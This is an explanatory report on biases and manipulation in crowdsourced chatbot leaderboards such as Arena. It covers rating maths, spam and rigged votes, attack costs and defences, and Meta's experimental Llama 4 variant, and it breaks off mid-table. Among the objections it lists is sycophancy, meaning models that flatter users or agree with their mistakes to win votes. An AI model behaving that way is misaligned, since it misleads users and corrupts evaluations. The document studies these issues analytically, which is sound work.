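# Biases in crowdsourced pairwise preference evaluation: spam votes, style over correctness, and voters who cannot judge the answer

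## How a preference-vote leaderboard turns votes into a ranking

A preference-vote leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models based on people's choices between pairs of answers. A visitor to a website writes a question, two unnamed chatbots answer it, and the visitor picks the answer they like better. A statistical model converts many of these choices into one score for each chatbot. The largest leaderboard of this kind is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. They later renamed it LMArena, and it has been called Arena since January 2026.

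AI companies widely cite their Arena scores, and in June 2026 The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, described the leaderboard as the de facto scorecard for the most advanced models. Critics doubt that the votes reflect the quality of the answers. How serious these doubts are depends on how Arena collects votes and which flaws in the votes its ranking calculation can correct.

### One battle

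Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Visitors write their own requests. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that then ran the site, gives examples that include a request for five suggestions on writing software with fewer bugs and another for a scene from a novel in which a wicked lamia coils around an adventurer. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. If the first answers are not enough to decide, the visitor can continue the conversation. The visitor then votes for one answer, a tie, or both being bad. The site reveals the names immediately after the vote and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, draws new models for the next response.

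Arena hides the models' names to stop people voting for a brand. Under the rules in its *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes do not count. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' paper on their method, describes a keyword filter that removes conversations containing the name of a model or its maker, because a chatbot that names itself is no longer anonymous.

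Some of the models in these battles are unreleased versions that developers submit under code names. Arena adds a version's score to the public leaderboard only if the developer decides to release that version and it meets Arena's requirements. A version can therefore collect thousands of votes without its score ever appearing on the leaderboard.

Each vote carries little information because it records neither the voter's reason nor how strongly they felt. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because they saw no way to hold so many different people to one grading standard, and because picking the better of two answers takes less effort than scoring each. In their data up to January 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 turns and the average answer had 269 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 200 English words. Most votes therefore came after one question and two fairly short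 answers.

### Why votes, and whose

Language models are usually compared on a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Such tests are cheap and anyone can repeat them, but Chiang and colleagues criticized them on three grounds. First, the questions are mostly closed, often multiple choice, while people use chatbots for open-ended work over several turns. Second, the questions stay the same for years, so they end up in the text used to train new models, and a high score may then reflect memory. Third, many complex tasks have no single right answer, so nobody can write a key for them. Collecting live questions from visitors avoids the leaks, and having visitors vote on the answers removes the need for a key.

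The founders also had to show that visitors' prompts were varied enough. They sorted the prompts by topic automatically and found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1% of the prompts. GPT-4 beat the open model Llama-2-70b-chat 96.7% of the time on 30 sample prompts about programming games in Python, but only 53.3% of the time, close to an even split, on 30 about film recommendations. Another AI model judged those answers, and 30 prompts are few, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But the gap is wide enough to show that an overall score depends on what visitors ask.

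By January 2024 Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, and listed this as a limitation of their work. Arena now describes a broader public of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, and presents this breadth as a strength, arguing that good evaluation reflects "lived experience, not just expert opinion". Voters are still self-selected, and they don't have to show any knowledge of a subject before voting on an answer about it.

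By June 2026 Arena had grown to more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors, according to *$100M in eight months*, a thank-you note to users from its chief executive, Angelopoulos. He compared taking part to democracy, where voting is how people are represented. Annualized revenue had by then passed $100 million, up from $30 million the previous December. In October 2026 the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which cited TechCrunch. Investors had valued it at $1.7 billion in January.

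Arena's income comes from selling evaluations to AI developers, whose models it ranks, and to other businesses. In its January funding announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories that use its evaluations to improve their models. Because the votes also guide the development of new models, errors in them can affect the products as well as the leaderboard.

### From votes to scores

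No visitor compares all the models, and some pairs of models may hardly ever meet. To get from scattered battles to one list, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. It gives every AI model one number, its strength, and assumes that the difference between two strengths fixes the probability that one beats the other. With s(A) and s(B) for the strengths of models A and B,

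P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If A and its opponent have equal strengths, A's probability of winning is one half. As A's strength rises above its opponent's, that probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. The probability depends only on the difference between the two strengths, so adding 50 to every strength would change no prediction.

Arena publishes the strengths on the scale familiar from chess. The computer code that bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, copied from Arena's own notebook uses a base of 10, a scale of 400 and a starting value of 1000. Arena calls the conversion purely cosmetic. In rating points, with R for a model's rating, the formula becomes

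P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Turned round, it gives the lead that belongs to a win rate p:

lead = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

A model that wins 70% of its battles against a rival has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. The base-10 logarithm of 2.33 is 0.368, and multiplying that by 400 gives a lead of about 147 points. Leads between neighbours on the leaderboard are usually far smaller, with win rates close to 50%.

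| Win rate | Lead in rating points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 52% | 14 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 70% | 147 |
| 80% | 241 |
| 90.9% | 400 |

In LMSYS's December 2023 table, for instance, GPT-4-Turbo led with 1217 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo had 1112. That 105-point lead implies that GPT-4-Turbo, the newer and much more capable model, would win only about 65% of battles between the two.

The site calculates ratings by maximum likelihood, which means finding the numbers that make the votes actually cast most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The site shows some pairs more often than others, mainly those whose order is still uncertain, so that fewer votes are needed. In a replay based on real data, random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the table of win rates as precisely as Arena's rule did with 4,400. To offset the uneven pairing, the calculation weights each vote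 by the inverse of its pair's chance of appearing, so if the site shows one pair four times as often as another, each vote on it counts a quarter as much.

Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which updates two players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, whose strength changes over time. A released language model mostly stays the same, and Arena has the full record of battles, so LMSYS replaced Elo with a method that ignores the order of battles. However, a company may change a hosted model without notice, so a model's strength is not always fixed. LMSYS rated the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152. It suggested that visitors might have preferred the older version, that the two versions might have faced different opponents, or that the visitors themselves might have changed. A rating therefore depends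 partly on a model's opponents and on who votes.

Putting all models on a single scale is also an assumption. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula gives A a 200-point lead over C and a predicted win rate of 76%, even if voters' actual preferences between A and C are different. A model that is much better at code than at fiction may not fit this scale. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold exactly, and their method for computing margins of error remains valid when it doesn't. In that case, the rating is the best single-number summary of the votes.

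Each published rating has a confidence interval, the range within which the rating plausibly lies given the number of votes. Arena uses these intervals to calculate a "rank spread" for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. Two models with overlapping spreads count as tied, even though one is listed above the other. The intervals account for random variation in who voted on what, but not for any systematic bias among voters.

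### Noise and bias

That omission matters because errors in votes can be random noise, which favours no model, or systematic bias, which favours one kind of answer, and the two have very different consequences.

Suppose that 10% of visitors vote at random and that a model would win 70% of its battles against a rival if everyone read the answers. Nine tenths of the votes split 70 to 30, and the remaining tenth splits evenly, so the model wins 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. Its lead shrinks from 147 points to about 131, but it stays ahead. The same is true of any model that would win more than half its battles, because random votes pull its win rate towards 50% and never past it. With this much noise, Arena would also need about 23% more votes to separate two nearly equal models with the same confidence, which is a minor burden for a site with tens of millions of votes.

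Random votes are sure to leave the order of the ranking unchanged only if they make up the same share of every model's votes. Suppose one model would win 70% of its battles against a common opponent and another would win 68%. If a fifth of the votes on the stronger model are random and none of the votes on the weaker one are, the stronger model's win rate drops to 66% and it ranks below the weaker one. A surge of careless voters when a popular new model arrives could have this kind of effect.

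Now suppose instead that 10% of voters always pick the longer answer. A better model that writes shorter answers wins 52% of the votes from everyone else but none from this 10%, so its overall win rate is 0.9 × 52% = 46.8%. Its 14-point rating lead becomes a 22-point deficit, and it ranks below the worse model. Collecting more votes does not correct the order; it only narrows the margin of error around the wrong win rate, from about one percentage point either way after 10,000 battles to a tenth of a point after a million.

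Under the same assumption, the better model stays ahead only if it wins more than 55.6% of the other voters' votes, which corresponds to a true lead of about 39 points. Many real gaps are smaller. In the December 2023 table, nine models, from Claude-2.1 to PPLX-70B-Online, were within 38 points of one another. The example exaggerates the effect, because hardly anyone votes on length alone and few models write the shorter answer every time. Still, it shows why a modest bias can reorder models with similar ratings without displacing one that leads by 150 points.

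### Voters who cannot tell which answer is right

Ignorance can work as noise or as bias. Take a question that has a right answer, and a battle in which one model gives it and the other does not. Let the informed share, k, be the share of votes cast by people able to tell which of the two answers is right. Assume for simplicity that they all vote for it. The rest have to go by something else, and they pick the right answer at some rate q. The right answer then wins this share of the votes:

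k + (1 − k) × q

If uninformed voters guess, q is 50%, and even a small informed share gives the right answer a majority. With k at 20%, it wins 60% of the votes. If uninformed voters prefer the wrong answer, perhaps because it is longer or sounds more confident, q falls below 50%. With q at 30% and the same k, the right answer wins only 44% of the votes. The informed share would have to be about 29% for the two answers to tie.

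Arena does not observe k, since voters give no reasons, but k must differ greatly between questions. A programmer can run the code in both answers to see which works, whereas someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness may have only the tone to judge by. The novel scene with the lamia has no right answer, so k has no meaning there. As models improve, their remaining errors probably become harder to spot, which would lower k on the questions that separate the best models. The founders compared a sample of votes with the judgements of graduate students who checked the facts. They found good agreement overall, but ordinary voters sometimes missed errors.

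### The objections and the main defence

Critics have raised five objections to rankings of this kind. Some votes are spam, cast without reading the answers or to lift a chosen model. Developers can test many private variants and publish only the best scorer, or tune a variant to win votes. Voters may reward length, headings and bold type over correctness, though Arena tries to remove this effect from its scores with a statistical adjustment called style control. Many people ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they are poorly equipped to judge the replies. Finally, a model that flatters its users or agrees with their mistakes (sycophancy) may win votes that an honest model loses. Careless votes mostly add noise, but the other objections concern bias, which more voters would not correct.

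Arena's defenders answer that the ranking measures preference, as it should. The Next Web (2026) wrote in January that Arena is about whether people prefer an answer, not whether it is factually correct. LMArena has called human preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex" and concluded that everyone should be able to contribute theirs.

This argument has considerable merit, because bias is always error relative to some target. In the example of the longer answers, the target was assumed to be the judgement of the other 90%. If the target is instead what visitors choose, 46.8% is the correct figure. It is hard to name a better standard for a birthday poem or a polite email than whether the reader likes it, and a person who finds bullet points easier to read is not making a mistake.

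The defence is much weaker when the vote does not reflect what the voter wanted. Someone who asks which dose of a medicine is safe wants the true answer. If they pick the wrong one because it sounds more certain, they would change their vote on learning the facts. The defence also does not cover spam votes, which express no preference between the answers, or a published score that a developer selected from many private attempts.

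It is also hard to reconcile with Arena's larger claims for its results. In the January funding announcement, LMArena spoke of measuring the "real utility" of AI and named law and medicine among the fields its evaluations cover. A hospital or law firm that consults the ranking presumably wants to know more than which answers people liked. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), the company now also measures factuality and models' ability to carry out tasks.

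## Careless and dishonest votes in four studies of Arena data

Arena lets anyone vote and cannot tell whether a voter read the answers. In 2024 and 2025, four groups of researchers estimated how much harm careless and dishonest votes could do, almost entirely by altering copies of Arena's published votes and recalculating the ranking. The groups asked different questions, so their best-known figures are more compatible than they look. One group moved models a few places with a tenth of the votes, and another changed first place with two votes.

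### Random votes

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated careless voters. They took about 55,000 votes that Arena had released, covering 64 models, and treated them as correct. They replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones and checked the new ranks of three arbitrarily chosen models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
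|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions. One of them, Llama-2-13b-chat, fell two places at 5% before it rose five at 10%. Zhao and colleagues concluded that even a small share of careless votes can noticeably change a model's rank. But a steady effect of carelessness would not produce this pattern, and evenly spread random votes should leave the order unchanged. Chance probably caused most of the reordering, through which votes the simulation happened to replace and which models the random votes happened to favor.

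A fresh set of entirely honest votes could also have moved a model several places, because the sample was small. The three models together took part in less than 10% of the battles, so each had fewer than about 1,900 on average. With 1,900 battles, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 2.2 percentage points, or 16 rating points, either way, even if every voter is careful. Models in the middle of the table are often closer together than that, as the nine closely rated models in the December 2023 table were.

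Settling the matter would require repeating the replacement hundreds of times and comparing the shifts with those from resampled honest votes. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error. Their result shows that the middle of this ranking was unsettled, but it gives no reliable estimate of what 10% careless votes would typically do. Nobody knows whether 10% is realistic either, since, according to the paper, no study has measured how ordinary visitors to such sites behave.

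### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They could not test every set, because the 57,477 votes in the release that Zhao and colleagues also used contain about 1.65 billion pairs of votes and far more sets of three. Instead, they adapted a statistical shortcut that estimates how much each vote widens the gap between two models' scores, selects the votes with the largest effect, and recalculates the ranking without them. Because they recalculated the ranking, every change they report is real. The shortcut can miss other sets that would have worked, so the true minimum may be lower.

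Removing two votes swapped the models in first and second place, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which model was fifth.

In both votes behind the change of leader, a version of GPT-4 lost to a much lower-ranked open model. One visitor had asked how to write Python classes that others can install. The other, a computer science student, wanted ideas for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. The researchers had a newer model, GPT-5.1, evaluate the answers, and it rated GPT-4's answer as the one a typical user would prefer in both cases. It described the rival answer to the Python question as incomplete. The voters may have clicked carelessly, but the student may also have liked the rival's suggestions of chatbots and image recognition better than GPT-4's memory allocators and compilers, and it isn't possible to tell from the vote alone.

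Upsets have this much influence because the Bradley-Terry calculation changes a score in proportion to how far a result is from the prediction. If a model is predicted to win 90% of its battles against a weak opponent, a win raises its score by 0.1 units and a loss lowers it by 0.9, so one loss cancels nine wins. Deleting a strong model's few defeats by weak ones therefore raises its score quickly.

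The researchers ran the same check on other rankings, including two from sport:

| Data | Who or what decided | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena | An AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (web pages and apps) | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
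| Search Arena (models that search the web) | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | An AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| Men's professional tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench is a set of 80 carefully written questions on skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing, with answers judged by 58 expert-level raters, mostly graduate students. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the expert raters and careful questions make its ranking so much sturdier. Other rows in the table make the raters' expertise look less important, since an AI judge produced a fairly sturdy ranking from the same questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, which leaves more room for clear gaps. The basketball ranking is more fragile than most of the AI leaderboards even though final scores are recorded carefully, so close competition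 is enough to make a ranking fragile.

The researchers tested the effect of close competition by removing every battle involving the second-placed model from the Arena data. Changing the leader then took 38 votes instead of two. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. That is only 0.1% of the votes, far below the share for MT-bench, so narrow gaps at the top don't explain the whole difference.

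This worst-case removal shows that the first GPT-4 version's lead over the second depended on two votes. It does not show how likely the ranking is to be wrong, because honest mistakes aren't concentrated in the most influential votes. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 runs. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97% of runs. On all the other data, no random removal of 1% changed the leader.

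The exercise also doesn't measure how easily someone could cheat, since an attacker can add votes but can't delete other people's. Arena's ranks based on confidence intervals were harder to change. Under that system, it took 29 removals rather than two to bring another model into first place, though that is still only 0.05% of the votes.

### Telling carelessness from disagreement

Arena could discard careless votes if they were easy to recognize. Survey researchers often try to remove such responses by dropping raters who disagree with everyone else. To test whether this would work for chatbots, Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates with a strong interest in language technology, gave them unlimited time, and let them ask questions about the task. The students scored answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on thesis, organization,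 reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style.

The raters agreed very little. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which on their scale is 100 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Agreement was highest, at 27, when raters compared the reasoning of a small and a large version of Llama 3, and lowest, at −12, when they compared the reasoning of the small Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Even though GPT-4o was clearly stronger than GPT-3.5, agreement about the thesis for that pair was no better than chance.

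This was a small study of deliberately subjective questions, and the students scored separate qualities instead of casting preference votes. Agreement is presumably higher when a visitor asks for working code. Still, if four careful people differ this much about an essay, a vote against the majority is poor evidence of carelessness. A filter that removed such votes would also discard honest minority preferences and make the ranking look more certain than it is.

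Zhao and colleagues add that divided votes can be informative. If visitors split evenly over two answers, the models may be equally good at that kind of request, and the ranking should reflect that. Divided votes become a problem when most requests produce them, because those requests then outweigh the ones on which the models differ.

A more promising approach is to judge voters by their whole record. People who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall, so a voter whose choices don't follow the usual pattern stands out. Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, published a detector that compares each user's votes with the historical pattern. At the stricter setting in their own test, it caught 13 of 25 known abnormal users. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

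Any such detector also needs enough votes from each person. The larger set of Arena records that researchers used in 2025 held 1.67 million votes from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each. Three or four votes are too few to establish a person's habits, so the detector can catch some heavy voters but will miss a visitor who clicks twice without reading and leaves. This weakness is tolerable because scattered careless votes mostly add noise, while a single person who casts hundreds of votes for one model does more harm and leaves a longer record to analyze.

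Arena could also ask voters for more information. Zhao and colleagues suggest requesting a written reason, which might make people think harder or abstain, and Huang, Shen and colleagues propose asking how confident the voter is. Either would make spam easier to spot but would also slow down voting, and the site depends on volunteers who come to use chatbots for free.

### Votes for a chosen model

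Dishonest votes are more dangerous than careless ones because they all shift a rating in the same direction. If a model would otherwise win half its battles, but 10% of the votes on it always go to it, its win rate rises to 55%, which adds 35 points to its rating. In the December 2023 table, that gain would have moved the last of the nine closely rated models above nearly all the others.

Zhao and colleagues repeated their simulation with votes of this kind. When 10% of votes were dishonest, all three models rose: Llama-2-7b-chat from 21st to 17th, Mistral from 36th to 29th, and Llama-2-13b-chat from 39th to 28th. This result is more convincing than the one for random votes because all three models moved in the same direction. At 1%, however, Llama-2-7b-chat fell two places even though the dishonest votes favoured it, which suggests that shifts of about two places in these simulations are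 due to chance.

Ten per cent is a large share, but the researchers think a cheat could reach it for a new model because Arena shows new models more often than old ones. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) give the requirement in absolute numbers in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Most of the group came from Google and several universities, but some belonged to Arena's own team, including Angelopoulos, now its chief executive. The group had told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and then worked with it on defences.

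They simulated an attacker on top of the 1.67 million recorded votes. The attacker could recognize the chosen model 95% of the time and voted, for or against it, only when it seemed to appear. They counted both the attacker's votes and its interactions, which were all the requests it sent, including those that led to no vote.

| Model | Change of rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
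| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama-13B | 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| Llama-13B | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The researchers say that moving a top model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their own figures contain two exceptions. Lifting GPT-4o mini from fourth to third took 1,236 votes, and pushing GPT-4o from third to fourth took 3,125. In both cases GPT-4o had to lose third place, which was hard because it already had more than 77,000 votes. Models at the bottom had only a few thousand votes each, so a cheat needed far fewer votes to move them.

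The attacker needs so many interactions because Arena chooses the models. With 129 models in the data and two in each battle, any one model appears in about 1.6% of battles. An attacker would have to send roughly 65 requests for each useful vote, and every request gives Arena another chance to detect the attack.

That ratio assumes that Arena shows all models about equally often, and would be far lower for a new model. In October 2024 Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated requests to the live site. A fifth of the answers came from two versions of Yi-Lightning, a model family released two days later. Since each battle has two answers, each version took part in about one battle in five. At that rate, a useful vote would take about five requests.

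### Votes between two other models

By voting only when the chosen model appears, an attacker wastes almost every battle. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that votes in the other battles can help too. The Bradley-Terry calculation fits all the ratings together, so a change in one model's rating alters the value of every result against that model.

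Votes can change the order of two models even when neither took part in the battles. Suppose a model T has played only against A, and the two are even. A and B have split 1,000 battles evenly. A rival, R, has played only against B and wins 52% of those battles, so R leads T by 13.9 points. If A then gets 42 more votes over B, it leads B by 542 wins to 500, or 14.0 points. T is still level with A, so it also rises and passes R.

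The effect is weaker on the real leaderboard, where most models have been compared with many others and those results keep their ratings stable. Min and colleagues measured the effect on about 1.7 million votes for 129 models. In an idealized version of the test, the attacker knew the name of every model. The table gives the average gain for six target models, which started at an average rank of 92.

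| Votes added by the attacker | Places gained using only the target's battles | Places gained using every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

Without rigging, the average rank stayed at 92. The targets still gained five or six places when they appeared in none of the attacker's battles, which confirms that votes between other models raise a target's rank.

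Min and colleagues write in their abstract that "hundreds" of new votes can improve a ranking. The smallest number in their detailed results is 5,000, for an average gain of five places. Hundreds might well be enough to gain one place in a crowded part of the table, but those results don't show it. They also count every battle the attacker joins as a vote, so their figures should be compared with the interactions that Huang, Nasr and colleagues counted. Min and colleagues needed far fewer interactions per place, with 5,000 for five places around rank 92, while Huang, Nasr and colleagues needed 10,000 for a single place at the very bottom.

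The method raised leading models much less. When Min and colleagues tried it on 22 other models, they gained about two places on average, roughly twice as many as with the simpler attack. The three that started in the top five rose by one place or not at all. However, one version of GPT-4 climbed from 12th to 5th under one variant of the method.

Huang, Shen and colleagues similarly found that every vote in the smallest sets of votes that changed Arena's ranking involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. A model's own battles evidently still matter most, and votes between other models are useful to an attacker mainly because there are so many of them.

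### What an attack costs and how defences raise the price

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated an attacker's bill with a simple formula:

total cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + preparation

The number of accounts needed depends on how many actions (votes or requests) the site allows per account. If the site has no defences, one free account is enough and requests cost almost nothing, so the only significant cost is preparation. The researchers estimate this at no more than $440, or $2.20 for each of 200 prompts.

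The $440 covers one-time preparation, not the full cost of reaching first place on Arena. The researchers note that Arena has always had some defences. The exercise is useful because it shows which cost each defence raises.

Requiring visitors to log in makes each account more expensive for an attacker, who needs an email address, social media profile or phone number for each one. Ordinary visitors already have these, so they pay nothing extra. But people may ask different questions or vote differently when they no longer feel anonymous, and some may leave, which would change whose preferences the site records.

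Limiting the number of requests per account forces an attacker to buy more accounts. If Arena allowed 100 requests per account, the 45,000 needed to move Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first would take 450 accounts. A lower limit would protect better but also stop enthusiastic honest users sooner. The researchers suggest setting the limit according to how much ordinary visitors use the site.

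CAPTCHAs make an attacker pay for every action, because commercial solving services charge for each CAPTCHA. Refusing repeated prompts, or giving them less weight, would add much more to the cost. The researchers estimate that the attacker would then spend about $2.20 on preparation per request, or $99,000 for 45,000 requests. Restricting repeated prompts would hinder an outsider more than a developer promoting its own model, because the developer already knows that model well.

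Anomaly tests limit how long an attacker can use an account. Huang, Nasr and colleagues tried one that flags a voter whose choices would occur less than 1% of the time among ordinary users. It caught naive attackers but missed better-informed ones. The test worked better when Arena added random errors to its published ratings, but the larger those errors are, the more often readers see models in the wrong order.

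Min and colleagues tested two further defences. Temporarily blocking accounts that cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple form of attack. The second defence discarded any new vote for the weaker model when the ratings gave the stronger one more than a 70% chance of winning. It cut the average gain from their own attack methods from nine or ten places to six or seven.

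The second filter has a serious drawback. When one model should win 75% of its battles against another, a quarter of careful voters will honestly prefer the weaker model's answer, and the filter would delete all of those votes. Every new vote left for that pair would favour the stronger model, so if Arena had underrated a model at first, its rating would be hard to correct.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues report that by January 2025 Arena had bot protection, limits on use and a way of detecting malicious users, and was adding login and further CAPTCHA checks. The bot protection did not stop the hundred automated requests that Zhao and colleagues sent in October 2024, and the site accepted their votes. They cast only ties, so as not to favour any model. A real attack would need tens of thousands of requests, and the limits on use might have stopped a larger run.

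Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that no defence will stop a wealthy attacker, who could hire many people to vote. Even $99,000 would be a minor expense for a company that spends millions on training a model. The risk of exposure is probably a stronger deterrent than the cost, because a large campaign would leave traces in Arena's records and everyone who took part would have to keep quiet.

### Whether anyone has done it

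In the same 2025 paper, Arena stated that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Its staff can see the full voting records, including data that outside researchers lack, so the statement makes a crude, large-scale campaign before 2025 unlikely. It is much weaker evidence against a careful campaign, because a competent attacker would try to look like an ordinary voter, and the founders' own detector missed about half of the abnormal users in its test.

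The four studies don't fill that gap, because they estimate what fraud could achieve and didn't search Arena's records for people who had committed it. The two odd votes that Huang, Shen and colleagues singled out, among 57,477, are no sign of a plot. A developer can also seek a higher rank without false votes, because Arena permits it to enter many private variants of a model and release the one that scores best.

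## Llama 4 Maverick and the testing of many private versions

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone can download and run. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company advertised a score of 1417 on Arena, enough for second place. The score belonged to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick that people could not download.

### Two Mavericks

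The Decoder article *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported on April 7 that several testers had found Maverick performed very differently on Arena than on other services, even when they used the instructions Meta recommended. The Interconnects newsletter article *Llama 4* attributed the difference to Arena's visitors having voted on a different model.

Arena responded with a statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on April 8, and published more than 2,000 battles for anyone to inspect. It also promised to add the downloadable version of Meta's model to the leaderboard. The Decoder reports that Meta's model consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis in the published battles. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* adds that the downloadable version lacked this expressive style.

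By April 12 the released version had its own rank, 32nd. The difference in quality may have been smaller than the drop of thirty places suggests, because many models in that part of the table had nearly the same score. Still, the gap was wide. Even with style control, Arena's adjustment for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped only from second place to fifth.

Meta told TechCrunch, in a statement quoted by AI News, that it often tries several variants and that this one was a "chat optimized version" that also did well on Arena. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, notes in Meta's defence that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. But nothing on the leaderboard warned readers that the result did not apply to the model they could download.

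Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, attributed the uneven quality that users saw to services that were still adjusting their set-ups. He also denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

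AI News reported that Arena apologized, but in the passages that Willison quoted, Arena does not apologize and mostly blames Meta. Arena said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. Arena also promised to update its rules.

The votes may have been honest. If visitors enjoyed the chatty version, its high score correctly measured their preference, and the error was attaching that score to a product that answered differently. Arena shares some responsibility because it listed a version that Meta had not released, though it later stated that it had always published results only for publicly available models.

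### Twenty-seven private variants

The experimental version was one of many that Meta had tried on the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 battles from Arena between January and March 2025 and used the unreleased models' replies about their identity to work out who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, but only one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. The paper places Meta's 27 variants in those three months in one passage and in a single month in another.

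Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops language models and competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared in few battles, and learned about private testing when they asked Arena why. They disclose this history in the paper. Working at Cohere gave them a commercial interest in the result, but also the access they needed for their experiments.

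Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large developers. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the rules for unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that larger companies submitted more because they built more models. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

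Both accounts can be partly right. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version did not make this clear. A small lab could have read the public rules without realizing that it could enter ten versions at once. Arena did not contest the count of 27, but whether it told some developers more than others remains in dispute. The absence of academic entries could mean that it did, but a simpler possible explanation is that universities rarely have a dozen candidate models to choose from.

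### Publishing the best of many entries

Because every score contains some luck, a developer that enters several variants and publishes only the highest score will usually publish a lucky one.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate when all the entries are equally good. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected gain from publishing the best of N entries is

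gain = c(N) × standard error

where c(N) is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the gain for a standard error of 5 rating points, which takes about 4,800 votes per entry if there are no ties, and for one of 11 points, which takes about 1,000.

| Equal entries tested | c(N) | Gain with a standard error of 5 | Gain with a standard error of 11 |
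|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
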